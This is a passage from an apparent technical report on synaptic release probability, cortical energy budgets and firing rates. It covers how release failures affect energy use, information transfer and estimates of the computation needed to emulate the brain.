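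For the same reason, a small rise in energy use can support many more spikes. The scans behind Lennie's figure come from people at rest. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025), a brain performing active tasks uses only 5% more energy than a resting one. If the cortex's energy use rose by 5% and all of the increase went to spikes, the firing rate at a P of 0.5 would rise by about 0.07 per second, or more than 40%. A total based on resting scans could therefore be somewhat low for a brain performing active tasks, but by far less than a factor of ten.

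### What newer budgets change

Lennie scaled up his energy figures from the rodent estimates in Attwell and Laughlin's *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001). In that budget, spikes account for 47% of signalling energy and the effects of transmitter on the receiving cell account for 34%. Conducting one rodent spike is estimated to take 3.84 × 10⁸ ATP molecules.

In the calculation AI Impacts quotes, Attwell and Laughlin started with the minimum sodium needed to carry a spike, 2.88 × 10⁸ ions. They multiplied this by four because sodium and potassium channels are open at the same time and their currents partly cancel. They then divided by three, the number of sodium ions the pump moves per ATP, to get the ATP used per spike.

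*Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* reports that a later energy budget by Howarth and colleagues lowers the estimate to 1.19 × 10⁸ ATP, less than a third of the old figure. If the minimum is still right, the multiplier has dropped from 4 to about 1.2. In the new budget, spikes account for around 20% of signalling energy and postsynaptic effects for 50%.

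Suppose the same reduction applies to human neurons. The fixed cost in the formula falls from 1.0 × 10⁹ to about 3.1 × 10⁸ ATP, and the totals for the cortex become:

| P | Spikes per second | Arrivals per second | Releases per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 4.2 × 10¹³ |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 7.7 × 10¹³ | 3.9 × 10¹³ |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2.9 × 10¹³ |

When spikes use little energy, arrivals nearly triple as P falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while releases drop by less than a third. Most of the energy goes to synaptic currents, so the budget nearly fixes the number of releases, and P mainly determines how many spikes it takes to produce them. In this case an energy budget is better for estimating releases than arrivals, yet some tallies use it to count arrivals.

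The newer budget also gives spikes and synapses a larger share of the energy than Lennie's does. Howarth's percentages leave out housekeeping, such as making proteins. Carlsmith notes that Howarth and colleagues assign a quarter of the total to housekeeping. With that included, spikes take about 15% of the energy (the 2026 network model uses a similar figure, about 16%) and postsynaptic effects take about 37%. Together they take about half, compared with roughly an eighth in Lennie's human cortex.

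If the human cortex divided its energy as rodent grey matter does, and each spike used as little energy as Howarth's figure suggests, the cortex could sustain about 2.0 spikes per neuron per second at a release probability (P) of 0.2. That would mean 6.7 × 10¹⁴ spike arrivals at synapses and 1.3 × 10¹⁴ transmitter releases per second. At a P of 0.5, it could sustain about 1.0 spike per neuron per second, which would mean 3.5 × 10¹⁴ arrivals and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ releases per second.

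Rodent percentages may not apply to humans. Lennie calculates that a human neuron uses 2.6 times as much energy as a rat neuron to maintain its resting voltage, which leaves less for spikes, and 3.3 times as much for each spike. AI Impacts thinks this scaling explains the gap between the energy budgets, but isn't particularly confident in the method. Part of the 3.3-fold difference comes from Lennie's assumption that human synapses are more reliable, so release probability also affects the comparison between species.

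Human neurons don't seem to get less energy overall than rodent neurons. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. Lennie's figures give 3.0 × 10⁹ ATP per cortical neuron per second, and the newer rodent budget gives 2.2 × 10⁹ without housekeeping, or about 3.0 × 10⁹ with it. The low estimate of the human firing rate therefore depends almost entirely on how much energy Lennie assigned to resting and spiking in a larger neuron.

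*Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* (Karbowski, 2012) relies less on rodent percentages. It fits a model of energy use to measurements of glucose consumption and synapse density at different ages. The fitted firing rates average about 1 spike per second across mammals. From before birth to adulthood, the human rates range from 0.02 to 1.1 spikes per second in the frontal cortex and from 0.5 to 2.0 in the temporal cortex. The rate for the visual cortex is 1.3, but the fit there is very poor, with a correlation of about 0.1.

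Karbowski also worked backwards from energy to release. From his fitted values for synaptic energy use, he calculated a release probability of 0.45 in the visual cortex of adult rats and 0.31 in that of adult cats. Both values are plausible, but they are not independent of his firing rates. Multiplying his release probabilities by his firing rates as if they were separate measurements would repeat the mistake described above.

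### Using recorded firing rates instead

An electrode counts a neuron's spikes whether or not they release transmitter, so a recorded firing rate does not depend on the release probability, P, assumed in the calculation. Changing P therefore changes the number of releases in proportion, but not the number of spikes arriving at synapses.

*Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* reports mean recorded rates of 1.5 to 4 spikes per second. With Lennie's figure of 3.3 × 10¹⁴ cortical synapses, between 5.0 × 10¹⁴ and 1.3 × 10¹⁵ spikes would arrive at synapses each second. At a release probability of 0.2, they would cause 1.0 × 10¹⁴ to 2.7 × 10¹⁴ transmitter releases per second.

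Those rates are probably higher than the average over all neurons, because an electrode detects active cells more easily than quiet ones. Carlsmith cites Shoham and colleagues (2005), who estimate that at least 90% of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. If the active tenth averaged 4 spikes per second and the rest almost never fired, the true mean would be about 0.4 spikes per second. Lennie had the same worry about his own group's recordings, in which 230 neurons in the visual cortex of lightly anaesthetised monkeys averaged 3 spikes per second.

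Energy still limits which recorded rates are believable for the whole cortex. Assuming a P of 0.5, Lennie calculates that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would require more energy than the entire brain normally uses. With a P of 0.2, his energy figures put the limit at about 2.7, and it would be higher still if each spike used less energy. A recorded average of 2 spikes per second would therefore be possible with a P of 0.2, though not under his original assumptions.

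The totals for the cortex at a P of 0.2, with 3.3 × 10¹⁴ contacts, are:

| Where the firing rate comes from | Spikes per second | Arrivals per second | Releases per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lennie's budget | 0.24 | 8.0 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| Lennie's budget with cheaper spikes | 0.44 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2.9 × 10¹³ |
| Rodent energy shares with cheaper spikes | 2.0 | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Recordings, uncorrected for silent cells | 1.5 to 4 | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ to 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0 to 2.7 × 10¹⁴ |

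The rest of the brain adds less to the total than one would expect from its number of neurons. Most neurons outside the cortex are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have few synapses each. The cerebellum's Purkinje cells have far more, perhaps 175,000 each if they resemble those of rats, but there are only about 15 million of them. That comes to 2.6 × 10¹² contacts, under 1% of Lennie's cortical total.

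In a passage that Open Philanthropy quotes, AI Impacts guesses that the whole brain has 1.3 to 2.3 times as many synapses as the cortex. If the other regions fired at the same average rate, the whole-brain totals for the first row of the table would be 1.0 to 1.8 × 10¹⁴ arrivals and 2.1 to 3.7 × 10¹³ releases per second. This is close to the middle of the simple sum, partly because Lennie's high synapse count offsets his low firing rate. Direct counts of the neocortex quoted in the same endnotes give only about 1.5 to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ synapses.

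### A check from glutamate recycling

Researchers can also estimate releases from transmitter use, without knowing P or the firing rate. After a contact releases glutamate, neighbouring support cells take up much of it and convert it into glutamine, which neurons turn back into glutamate. Researchers can track this cycle in living people by giving them labelled glucose and following the label with magnetic resonance. Dividing the cycling rate by the amount of glutamate in a vesicle should give the number of releases per unit time.

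*Measurement of glucose metabolism in the occipital lobe and frontal cortex* reports that healthy volunteers made glutamine at 0.23 micromoles per gram per minute in the occipital lobe and 0.45 in the frontal cortex. At those rates, all 475 grams of cortex would make 1.1 to 2.1 × 10¹⁸ molecules of glutamine per second.

Lennie's budget allows roughly 10,000 ATP for recycling the contents of one vesicle. Converting a single glutamate molecule into glutamine uses one ATP, so a vesicle in his budget can't contain more than about 10,000 glutamate molecules. On that basis the cortex would release at least 1.1 to 2.1 × 10¹⁴ vesicles per second, and more if vesicles hold fewer molecules.

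The glutamate figure disagrees with Lennie's budget, which gives 2.7 × 10¹³ releases at a release probability (P) of 0.5 and 1.6 × 10¹³ at 0.2. It is 4 to 8 times the first number and 7 to 13 times the second. No value of P makes the two estimates agree, because the glutamate figure is above 4.9 × 10¹³, the most releases the budget allows at any P.

Some of the glutamine may have nothing to do with synaptic transmission. Glutamate also takes part in ordinary metabolism, and Shen (2013), in *Modeling the glutamate–glutamine neurotransmitter cycle*, says this makes its two roles harder to separate. In the frontal cortex, glutamine synthesis was about twice as fast as in the occipital lobe, but the main energy-producing cycle was about a third slower, which is odd if both follow synaptic activity.

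However, Shen reports that experiments in several laboratories since 1994 have consistently linked the glutamate cycle to a large share of the brain's energy demand. This is hard to reconcile with a budget that leaves an eighth of the cortex's energy for spikes and synapses together. The glutamate figure agrees with the totals from rodent energy shares, and at a P of 0.2 it corresponds to 1.6 to 3.2 spikes per second, which is within the recorded range or close to it. Lennie's 0.16 spikes per second is therefore more likely too low than too high, so a tally based on it should allow for several times as many releases.

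## What a failed release costs the brain and what it tells the next cell

A spike that releases no transmitter still uses energy to reach the synapse, which must then remove the calcium that the spike let in. When a spike does release transmitter, the brain also uses energy on recycling the vesicle and its transmitter and on the currents in the receiving cell.

(Contacts use some energy even when no spike comes. *Synaptic vesicle pools are a major hidden resting metabolic burden* names the stock of stored vesicles as a large part of it. That cost is the same for a failure, a success and silence, so it drops out of the comparison.)

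### The energy used by a failure

Lennie took the cost per vesicle unchanged from Attwell and Laughlin's rodent figures in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, and scaled up only the number of contacts and the length of the axons and dendrites. Conducting one human spike takes 9.2 × 10⁸ ATP by his figures. Shared among 17,500 contacts, that is 5.3 × 10⁴ per arrival. (The rounded 1.0 × 10⁹ in the firing-rate formula would make it 5.7 × 10⁴.)

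| Cost at one contact | ATP | When the brain pays it |
|---|---|---|
| Conducting the spike, one contact's share | 5.3 × 10⁴ | every arrival |
| Removing calcium | about 1.3 × 10⁴ | every arrival, though Lennie counts it only for releases |
| Recycling the vesicle and its transmitter | about 1.0 × 10⁴ | releases only |
| Pumping out ions that entered the receiving cell | 1.4 × 10⁵ | releases only |

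By Lennie's accounting, a failed release uses 5.3 × 10⁴ ATP molecules, about a quarter of the 2.1 × 10⁵ used by a successful one. But calcium also enters when release fails. Counting the ATP this requires for every arriving spike raises the figure for a failure to 6.6 × 10⁴, a little under a third of that for a success. This may be a slight overestimate, since spikes that let in less calcium are more likely to fail.

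*Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) gives the newer, lower estimate of energy per spike that raised the firing rates in the whole-cortex totals. If their correction applies to Lennie's human neuron, conduction takes 1.6 × 10⁴ ATP per spike arrival. A failure then uses about a tenth as much energy as a success, or a sixth with calcium included.

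The rodent energy budget gives a similar result without scaling to humans. Howarth and colleagues assign 21% of signalling energy to spikes and 59% to all synaptic processes. If the release probability (P) is 0.25 and the energy for calcium is attributed to releases, a failure uses about 8% as much energy as a success.

All these ratios divide the axon's energy use equally among its contacts, which is only a convention. The spike has to travel the whole axon even if just one contact at the far end releases transmitter. If a single contact fails, the brain saves only the energy that release would have used.

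A failure therefore uses little energy, but at a release probability of 0.2 there are four failures for every success. The next table includes the energy used to handle calcium for every arriving spike and is based on one vesicle per success.

| P | ATP per success, including the failures around it | Share used by failures | ATP per success with cheaper spikes | Share used by failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
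| 1 | 2.1 × 10⁵ | 0% | 1.8 × 10⁵ | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 × 10⁵ | 24% | 2.1 × 10⁵ | 14% |
| 0.2 | 4.8 × 10⁵ | 55% | 2.9 × 10⁵ | 40% |
| 0.1 | 8.0 × 10⁵ | 73% | 4.4 × 10⁵ | 60% |

At the working value of 0.2, failures account for around half of the energy used by spikes and synapses, so a model that ignores this energy can be far off. For example, the model in *Effects of Metabolic Energy on Synaptic Transmission and Dendritic Integration* (Yuan, Huo and Fang, 2018) counts 1.64 × 10⁵ ATP for each vesicle released and leaves out calcium for simplicity, so a failed release uses no energy at the model synapse.

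### Why the sending side favours reliability

Since every failure wastes some energy, an energy-efficient synapse should rarely fail. Measurements from fruit fly larvae support this, at least for the sending side. *High probability neurotransmitter release sites represent an energy efficient design* (Lu, Chouhan and colleagues, 2016) compared two motor neurons that contact the same muscle fibre. One has about 223 release sites, each with a release probability of 0.33, and the other has 747 with a probability of 0.11. Both release 70 to 80 vesicles per spike.

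The neuron with the less reliable sites let in more calcium in total and used 3.9 million ATP per spike to remove it, compared with 2.2 million for the other. Both neurons used more ATP to remove calcium than to recycle the transmitter. Overall, the reliable sites released 0.13 glutamate molecules per ATP used on the sending side, compared with 0.06 for the unreliable ones. In the group's model, efficiency peaks at a release probability of about 0.76.

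The peak is so high because release climbs steeply with calcium. If the odds of release, v/(1 − v), grow with the fourth power of the calcium that enters, as in the curve for rat cortex given earlier, then doubling the calcium multiplies the odds by 16. That is enough to raise v from 0.2 to 0.8, which yields four times the releases. Under the same assumption, calcium per release is lowest at a v of 0.75, almost the same as the fly result.

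Lu and colleagues counted only the energy used on the sending side, although most of the energy goes on currents in the receiving cell. Including those currents would narrow the relative gap in energy use between reliable and unreliable sites, but it wouldn't change the best release probability, because they add the same amount for each vesicle. The best release probability does depend on how output is measured. If every vesicle is equally valuable, failures only waste energy, whichever energy uses are counted. Failures can improve efficiency only if a second vesicle is worth less than the first. To find out when that happens, we have to measure what the vesicles achieve, and most researchers measure it as information.

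### What the next cell learns

Consider a contact with one release site and no memory. In each short time bin a spike arrives with probability s, and it causes a release with probability P. An observer who sees only the releases learns, on average,

I = H(sP) − s × H(P)

bits per bin about whether a spike came, where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability x. The first term is the uncertainty about whether a release occurs. The second is the part of it that comes from chance at the synapse, which has nothing to do with the spikes.

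| With s = 0.1 | P = 1 | P = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per bin | 0.469 | 0.088 |
| Releases per bin | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Bits per release | 4.7 | 3.5 |

When the release probability P drops from 1 to 0.25, the number of releases falls to a quarter, but the information the synapse transmits falls to less than a fifth. If the chance of a spike in each time bin is 10%, a release provides log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits, at any P, because it always shows that a spike came. Information falls further than the number of releases because bins without a release become less informative. With a perfect synapse, such a bin shows that no spike came. When P is 0.25, it only lowers the chance of a spike from 10% to 7.7%, because the observer can't tell a failed release from the absence of a spike.

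In this model, failures never increase the information per release, whatever the value of s. I is a convex function of P that starts at zero, so I/P rises until P reaches 1.

A review by Harris, Jolivet and Attwell, quoted in BioNumbers' *Information speed arriving at- and transmitted from- synapse*, uses the same kind of synapse with more realistic inputs, four spikes per second and an s of 0.01. At a P of 0.25, the synapse passes on 6.8 of the 32 bits that arrive each second, using about 24,000 ATP per bit. At a P of 1, it passes on all 32, using 20,500 ATP per bit. The unreliable synapse uses more ATP per bit even though the calculation counts only the energy used by releases. If we add the energy used when spikes arrive, taken from the energy table, the gap widens to about 60,000 ATP per bit at a P of 0.25 against 26,000 at a P of 1, or 39,000 against 22,000 if spikes use less energy.

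So the usual explanation, that synapses fail in order to save energy, doesn't work for a single contact that receives unrelated spikes. If that explanation is right, the saving must come from something the simple model leaves out.

### Several contacts, or several spikes, for one message

It leaves out that an axon often makes several contacts onto the same cell. Four reliable contacts release four vesicles for each spike, and three of those add no information about whether the spike came, though they do make the response bigger, which this measure ignores. If each contact releases a vesicle for only a quarter of spikes, the connection releases one vesicle per spike on average and still responds to 68% of spikes. With s at 0.01, the information per release rises from 2.0 bits to 5.0.

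The same review found that the most economical release probability falls as an axon makes more contacts onto a cell, according to BioNumbers. With only release costs in the sum, the best value for four contacts would be as near zero as possible, which can't be right. The cost of arrivals sets a floor. Including it, and counting each contact as one release site, the formula gives these values:

| Release sites in the connection | Most economical release probability | Measured |
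|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.25 to 0.4 |
| 10 | about 0.2 | about 0.1 |

The calculated ranges cover both Lennie's estimate of the energy used per spike and the lower estimate. The fit is surprisingly good for such a crude model, and the measurements have the weakness already described, that overestimating the number of sites means underestimating the release probability at each. Still, this seems the strongest argument that failures save energy, because it needs no special assumptions about how the receiving cell works.

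Spikes can be redundant in time as well. Suppose a neuron fires only in pairs of spikes, with a pair in one of every ten bins on average. A perfect synapse releases two vesicles per pair and conveys 2.3 bits per release. A synapse that releases on half the spikes signals only three quarters of the pairs but conveys 3.0 bits per release. A synapse that always releases on the first spike and never on the second does best, conveying 4.7 bits per release.

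*Enhancement of information transmission efficiency by synaptic failures* (2004) reaches this result for more general spike trains. When spikes tend to cluster, a synapse that sometimes fails can convey more information per vesicle than one that never does. The improvement is greater if the synapse depresses, meaning that each release makes the next one less likely, than if it fails at a constant rate. But depression isn't enough by itself, because in the model of *Short-term synaptic depression can increase the rate of information transfer*, stronger depression reduces the information and the number of releases by the same proportion, so the information per release stays the same.

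What the information is about also matters. In *Local Design Principles at Hippocampal Synapses Revealed by an Energy-Information Trade-Off*, Mahajan and Nadkarni (2020) doubt that each spike in the hippocampus carries its own meaning. Many cells there fire a burst when the animal crosses a particular place and are nearly silent elsewhere. The researchers simulated a synapse that receives bursts of about 3 to 30 spikes and asked how well its releases in each burst reflect the strength of the signal that produced the burst.

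In the model, a spike makes release more likely for about the next 150 milliseconds (facilitation), and a released vesicle takes about two seconds to replace. With both effects included, the information rate barely depended on the contact's initial release probability. A contact that usually fails on the first spike becomes more reliable during the burst, while one that starts out reliable runs low on vesicles. When one spike in a burst of 20 releases no transmitter, very little information is therefore lost, though the axon and the calcium pumps use as much energy on that spike as on any other.

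### Many inputs and one output

The best-known argument, from Levy and Baxter in 2002, is about the whole receiving neuron, which adds up thousands of inputs and produces a single train of spikes. That train can carry only a small part of the information that came in. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* puts the incoming information at roughly 1,000 times the outgoing, so the information lost to failed releases is probably minor compared with what the neuron discards anyway. Levy and Baxter therefore treat failures as part of the cell's summation and look for the failure rate at which the sum contains exactly as much information as the cell can send on.

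Their answer is f ≈ 4^(−H), where f is the failure rate and H is the entropy of the cell's own firing in bits per time bin. It follows from a short calculation. Let n inputs each deliver a spike with probability s, and let each spike cause a release with probability P = 1 − f. The number of releases per bin has a variance of nsP(1 − sP). Chance at the synapses accounts for nsP(1 − P) of that. When n is large, the information in the sum is half the logarithm of the ratio:

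I ≈ ½ log₂[(1 − sP) / (1 − P)] ≈ ½ log₂(1/f)

The last step assumes s is small. Setting I equal to H gives the rule. Because n cancels out, the best failure rate doesn't depend on how many inputs the neuron has.

Suppose a neuron has 10,000 inputs, and it and each of its inputs fire in one time bin out of 100. If its synapses never failed, its summed input would contain about 5.4 bits per bin, but its output can carry only 0.08 bits. The rule gives a failure rate of 0.89, so about a ninth of the releases would be enough for the summed input to contain as much information as the neuron's spikes can convey.

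But the prediction depends heavily on the length of the bin. For a neuron that fires once per second, the best P is 0.03 with the 2.5-millisecond bins of the Harris review, 0.11 with 10-millisecond bins, and 0.48 with 100-millisecond bins. Nobody knows the right bin for a cortical neuron, so the fact that the rule can produce realistic values is weak evidence for it. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* reports best values of P from 0.2 to 0.8 for reasonable firing rates, a range so wide that most measured synapses would fall within it.

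A neuron could also discard information using fewer resources. With a ninth as many contacts, all perfectly reliable, it would receive the same number of vesicles, and the axons that supply it would have fewer contacts to reach. The sum of its inputs would still contain more information than its output can carry. If failures are the better solution, there must be some benefit in receiving unreliable input from 10,000 cells instead of reliable input from 1,100, perhaps because the neuron can later strengthen the inputs that matter. Levy and Baxter's calculation shows that failures needn't reduce the information a neuron can send on, but not that they are the most economical design.

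### What the experiments varied

*Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses* tested how the strength of synapses from the eye to the thalamus affects their efficiency, though it is often cited to support the slightly different idea that synapses fail in order to save energy. Harris and colleagues used a dynamic clamp, which injects current into a living cell as if its synapses were stronger or weaker than they are. Stronger synapses could have conveyed up to four times as much information, but less efficiently than synapses of natural strength.

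The follow-up, *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses*, found the same at the next synapse along the pathway, which is much weaker. The researchers first simulated a cortical cell with about 1,900 excitatory and 460 inhibitory inputs from the cortex and 470 from the thalamus, then repeated the test on cells in slices of rat brain. In both the simulation and the slices, making the thalamic inputs stronger or weaker than normal reduced the information per unit of energy.

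Both studies changed the size of the response but not its probability, and the simulated synapses in the second study never failed. The studies are therefore good evidence that synapses use current sparingly, but they provide little evidence about whether release failures are beneficial.

Both also compared information with the energy used by currents in the receiving cell, and left out the energy needed to bring the spike to the synapse. Including a fixed amount of energy for each arriving spike could make the most efficient strength higher. In the data from the eye-to-thalamus connection, efficiency at three times the natural strength was 73% of the peak, so about 2.2 times as much information got through. Tripling the strength would be more efficient if the arrival energy were more than about 0.7 times the energy the currents use at natural strength. It is probably less than that at such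 a strong connection, but could well be more at an ordinary cortical contact with a P of 0.2.

### Energy and precision

In *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity*, Malkin, O'Donnell and Houghton (2026) study how much the response varies from spike to spike, which failures affect directly. They used five published sets of recordings, made before and after synapses changed in strength, to ask whether each synapse was as consistent as its energy supply allowed. They held the average response fixed in the comparison, so the energy used on currents in the receiving cell hardly matters.

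The model of energy use that worked best has a large term for pumping out calcium, proportional to the fourth root of the odds of release, p/(1 − p), and a smaller term proportional to the number of release sites, N. In the binomial model, precision, measured as the squared average response divided by its variance, equals N times the odds. If both energy terms grow in proportion to the total energy E, then N grows as E and the odds as E⁴, so precision grows as E⁵. Doubling the precision would therefore take only about 15% more energy.

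The recorded synapses lay close to the minimum-energy line. However, Malkin and colleagues inferred the energy from the responses, in arbitrary units, and didn't measure ATP. The fifth power also follows from the energy terms they chose. Their result fits the idea that synapses tolerate failures because precision takes energy, but it doesn't establish how much energy a failure uses.

Stone (2026, *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance*) combines this relation with the eye-to-thalamus data. He assumes that efficiency peaks at the synapse's natural strength and that the current's energy is a fixed share of the synapse's whole budget. The rest of the efficiency curve then follows with no free parameters, and it accounts for 77% of the variation in the measurements. The model also gives 3.58 bits for each spike that produces a response, close to the 3.6 bits that earlier researchers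 measured at that connection.

Multiplying 3.58 bits by the brain's spike arrivals, or even by its releases, would be a mistake because the figure requires a squared average response about 142 times the variance. In the binomial model, that ratio requires 142 release sites with a v of 0.5, or 36 with a v of 0.8. For a contact with one site and a P of 0.25, the ratio is one third, and Stone's formula gives 0.2 bits per spike.

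How much information failures lose depends on what else the cell receives. A lone contact that fails on three quarters of unrelated spikes loses about 80% of the information in them, but a neuron that sums 10,000 such contacts may lose nothing that its own spikes could have carried. The axon and the calcium pumps use energy on every failure, whether or not useful information is lost.

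## Deciding whether the randomness must be reproduced

A computer that does the brain's work may not need to imitate release failures. It can replace each random synapse with a fixed one that adds the average effect each time a spike arrives, which takes one addition per arrival whatever the release probability (P) is.

If failures are only noise, leaving them out of the program should change little. If the randomness does something useful, the program has to draw random outcomes or get the same benefit some other way.

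### Reasons to expect little extra cost

Carlsmith guesses, for several reasons, that modelling the randomness would add little computation. The binomial distribution of releases is simple, and Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought that drawing from an approximation to it would take little computation. Carlsmith also has the impression that noise is easy to add to an information-processing system and hard to limit. He suspects that the brain uses random synapses largely because reliable ones need more release sites.

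His last reason, that many network models leave the randomness out, is the weakest. Chris Eliasmith's Spaun, a simulation with about 6.5 million model neurons, handles perception, pattern recognition and movement. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019* (2019), Eliasmith leaves randomness out of his models mainly because the large computers available to him are deterministic. He would probably use computers with built-in randomness if cheap ones existed. Spaun shows that a network can do a good deal without random synapses, but Eliasmith didn't base his choice on evidence about the brain.

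Erik De Schutter is more doubtful in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter, September 17, 2019* (2019). He says that only about 20% of spikes trigger a release and that nobody has fully explained why. He considers it an open question whether draws from a simple distribution would be enough or whether the brain controls the randomness in more complex ways. He also thinks many common simplifications in brain models are based more on habit than on science, which further weakens the argument from existing models.

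Complex control of release could take a lot of computation even if random draws take little. If P at each contact depended on what many nearby cells were doing, a program would have to compute P before drawing. Carlsmith's high-end figure of 100 FLOP per arrival allows for some of this. Subtracting Sarpeshkar's 40 FLOP for the synaptic current leaves 60 for everything else, including complex control of release.

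### How much variation an average removes

Averaging works best when a neuron adds up many independent arrivals, because the chance differences between them largely cancel. If 1,000 spikes arrive at contacts with one release site each and a P of 0.2, they cause 200 releases on average. The variance is 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 160, so the standard deviation is 12.6. The number of releases falls between 175 and 225 about 95% of the time, so a program that always adds the equivalent of 200 releases is rarely wrong by more than an eighth.

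But a neuron usually adds up fewer arrivals, because each input's effect on its voltage soon fades. With 10,000 contacts that each receive 0.1 to 1 spike per second, it gets only 20 to 200 arrivals in 20 milliseconds.

| Arrivals added up | Average releases at P = 0.2 | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1.8 | 45% |
| 200 | 40 | 5.7 | 14% |
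| 1,000 | 200 | 12.6 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |

Even a 14% variation can matter if the neuron is close to firing. In the row with 200 arrivals, a neuron that needs 45 releases to fire does so about 21% of the time with random contacts and never with averaged ones. If it needs only 35, it fires about 83% of the time with random contacts and always with averaged ones.

*Noisy Synaptic Conductance* also describes how noise helps a neuron respond to inputs that are too weak on average to make it fire, but makes its response to stronger inputs less dependable. Modern theories of brain networks suggest that the average input is too weak most of the time and that fluctuations trigger the spikes. If so, a model with averaged synapses would miss many spikes. Making the model neurons more excitable would restore some of them, but not the wider range of inputs to which a noisy neuron can respond.

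A modeller could instead keep the averages and add to each neuron's total input one random fluctuation with the variance that the failures would have caused. This takes one random draw per neuron at each time step instead of one each time a spike arrives at a synapse. It should work well if the neuron responds only to its total input, and less well if it matters which of its branches received the releases.

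Failures are also not the only reason a neuron's input varies, because the number of arrivals varies too. With one release site per contact and the same P everywhere,

variance of releases = P² × variance of arrivals + P(1 − P) × mean arrivals

An averaged model keeps only the first term. Suppose each of 10,000 contacts has a 2% chance of receiving a spike in a given 20 milliseconds, so 200 spikes arrive on average. If the spikes are independent, the first term is about 8 and the second is 32, so averaging removes 80% of the variance. If every pair of inputs has a correlation of just 0.01, the first term rises to about 790 while the second stays at 32, so averaging removes only 4%.

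Becker, Baccelli and Taillefumier (2025), in *Subthreshold moment analysis of neuronal populations driven by synchronous synaptic inputs*, argue that real neurons are in the second situation. In living animals, neurons' voltages fluctuate a lot, and the voltages of two neurons recorded simultaneously tend to rise and fall together. With a realistic number of synapses, the group's models could explain this if the inputs were weakly synchronised, but not if they were independent. In their equations a synapse opens at every spike it receives, so the models produced large fluctuations without release failures.

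This is good support for averaging, although the mathematics unrealistically assumes that synchronised inputs arrive at exactly the same moment. However, the group's earlier simulations with looser timing gave similar results.

### Networks with the same average but different behaviour

Small errors at single neurons could still add up as a signal passes through a network. In *Signal Propagation in Feedforward Neuronal Networks with Unreliable Synapses*, Guo and Li (2018) simulated ten layers of 100 excitatory neurons. Every neuron connects to all 100 neurons in the next layer, and all synapses have the same strength and the same P.

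The pair tested two kinds of signal. One was a volley, in which the neurons of the first layer all fire at once. With a synaptic strength of 1 nanosiemens, a volley died out before the last layer when P was 0.19, but could reach it when P was 0.25. At a P of 0.8, it travelled faster and stayed more tightly synchronised. With synapses twice as strong and a P of 0.7, it broke up into several volleys. The other signal was a firing rate that rose and fell, which the network passed on best at an intermediate P.

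Those differences could just reflect how much input each neuron received on average. Guo and Li therefore compared networks with different values of P but the same product of synaptic strength and P, which keeps the average constant. The networks still behaved differently, in some cases substantially. When P was low and the synapses were strong, the larger fluctuations made some neurons fire more than once, which tended to break up volleys. When P was high, neurons fired almost in unison, which made them worse at passing on a firing rate if the average input was large.

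Replacing random synapses with their averages is equivalent to raising P to 1 and weakening the synapses to match, so this result is a reason not to do it automatically. The effect is probably smaller in the cortex if neurons there receive many inputs at once. Each simulated neuron has only 100 inputs, so when they all fire together at a P of 0.2, the number of releases varies by 20% of its average. With 10,000 simultaneous inputs, it would vary by 2%. The simulated networks also hadn't learned any task. A modeller who averaged the synapses of a trained network could retrain it afterwards, and it might then do the task just as well.

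Guo and Li also tested an idea behind the lower count, that a computer could use fewer synapses if all of them were reliable. They built networks in which each possible synapse existed with probability P and always transmitted. The computer made its random choices only once, when it built the network. On average, such a network has as many spike arrivals as the original has transmitter releases.

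At a P of 0.6, the two kinds of network passed on firing rates almost equally well. At 0.2, the reliable network did better when its synapses were strong. Volleys survived somewhat more often in the unreliable network, because some neurons in the reliable one happened to have many more inputs than others and fired too readily. So at a P typical of the brain, a simulated network with fewer, reliable synapses can match the number of releases and still behave differently. Guo and Li conclude only that modellers should be careful about swapping one kind of synapse for the other, not that unreliable synapses are better.

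### Learning where to be reliable

Real synapses differ in P, and the differences could be useful even if the randomness isn't. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* describes a network that researchers in Zurich trained in 2021 to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. Each synapse had its own P, which started at the minimum of 0.25. P rose by 0.07 if a training step called for a large change in the synapse's average strength, and otherwise fell by 0.07. The synapses that mattered most for the task therefore became the most reliable.

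The researchers compared this network with one whose synapses never failed and another whose synapses all had the same fixed P, equal to the average the first network had learned. The network with learned probabilities extracted the most information about the digits per unit of energy. The one with a fixed P needed more energy than the network that never failed, so the benefit came from learning which synapses to make reliable, not from randomness alone.

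After training, only a few synapses had a high P. Removing the others first did much less damage than removing synapses at random. If the brain works the same way, a computer might be able to leave out many synapses that rarely release, along with the spikes that arrive at them. In the main comparison, energy means the synapses' average strength, which excludes the energy used each time a spike arrives. The researchers separately measured the energy used by the neurons' own activity.

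The same group used P to help a network remember old tasks, which networks often forget as they learn new ones. The network learned to tell odd digits from even ones, first with 0 and 1, then with 2 and 3, and so on through five pairs. The group multiplied each synapse's learning rate by 1 − P, so a synapse with a P of 0.9 changed at a tenth of the base rate. They also froze P once it passed a set level.

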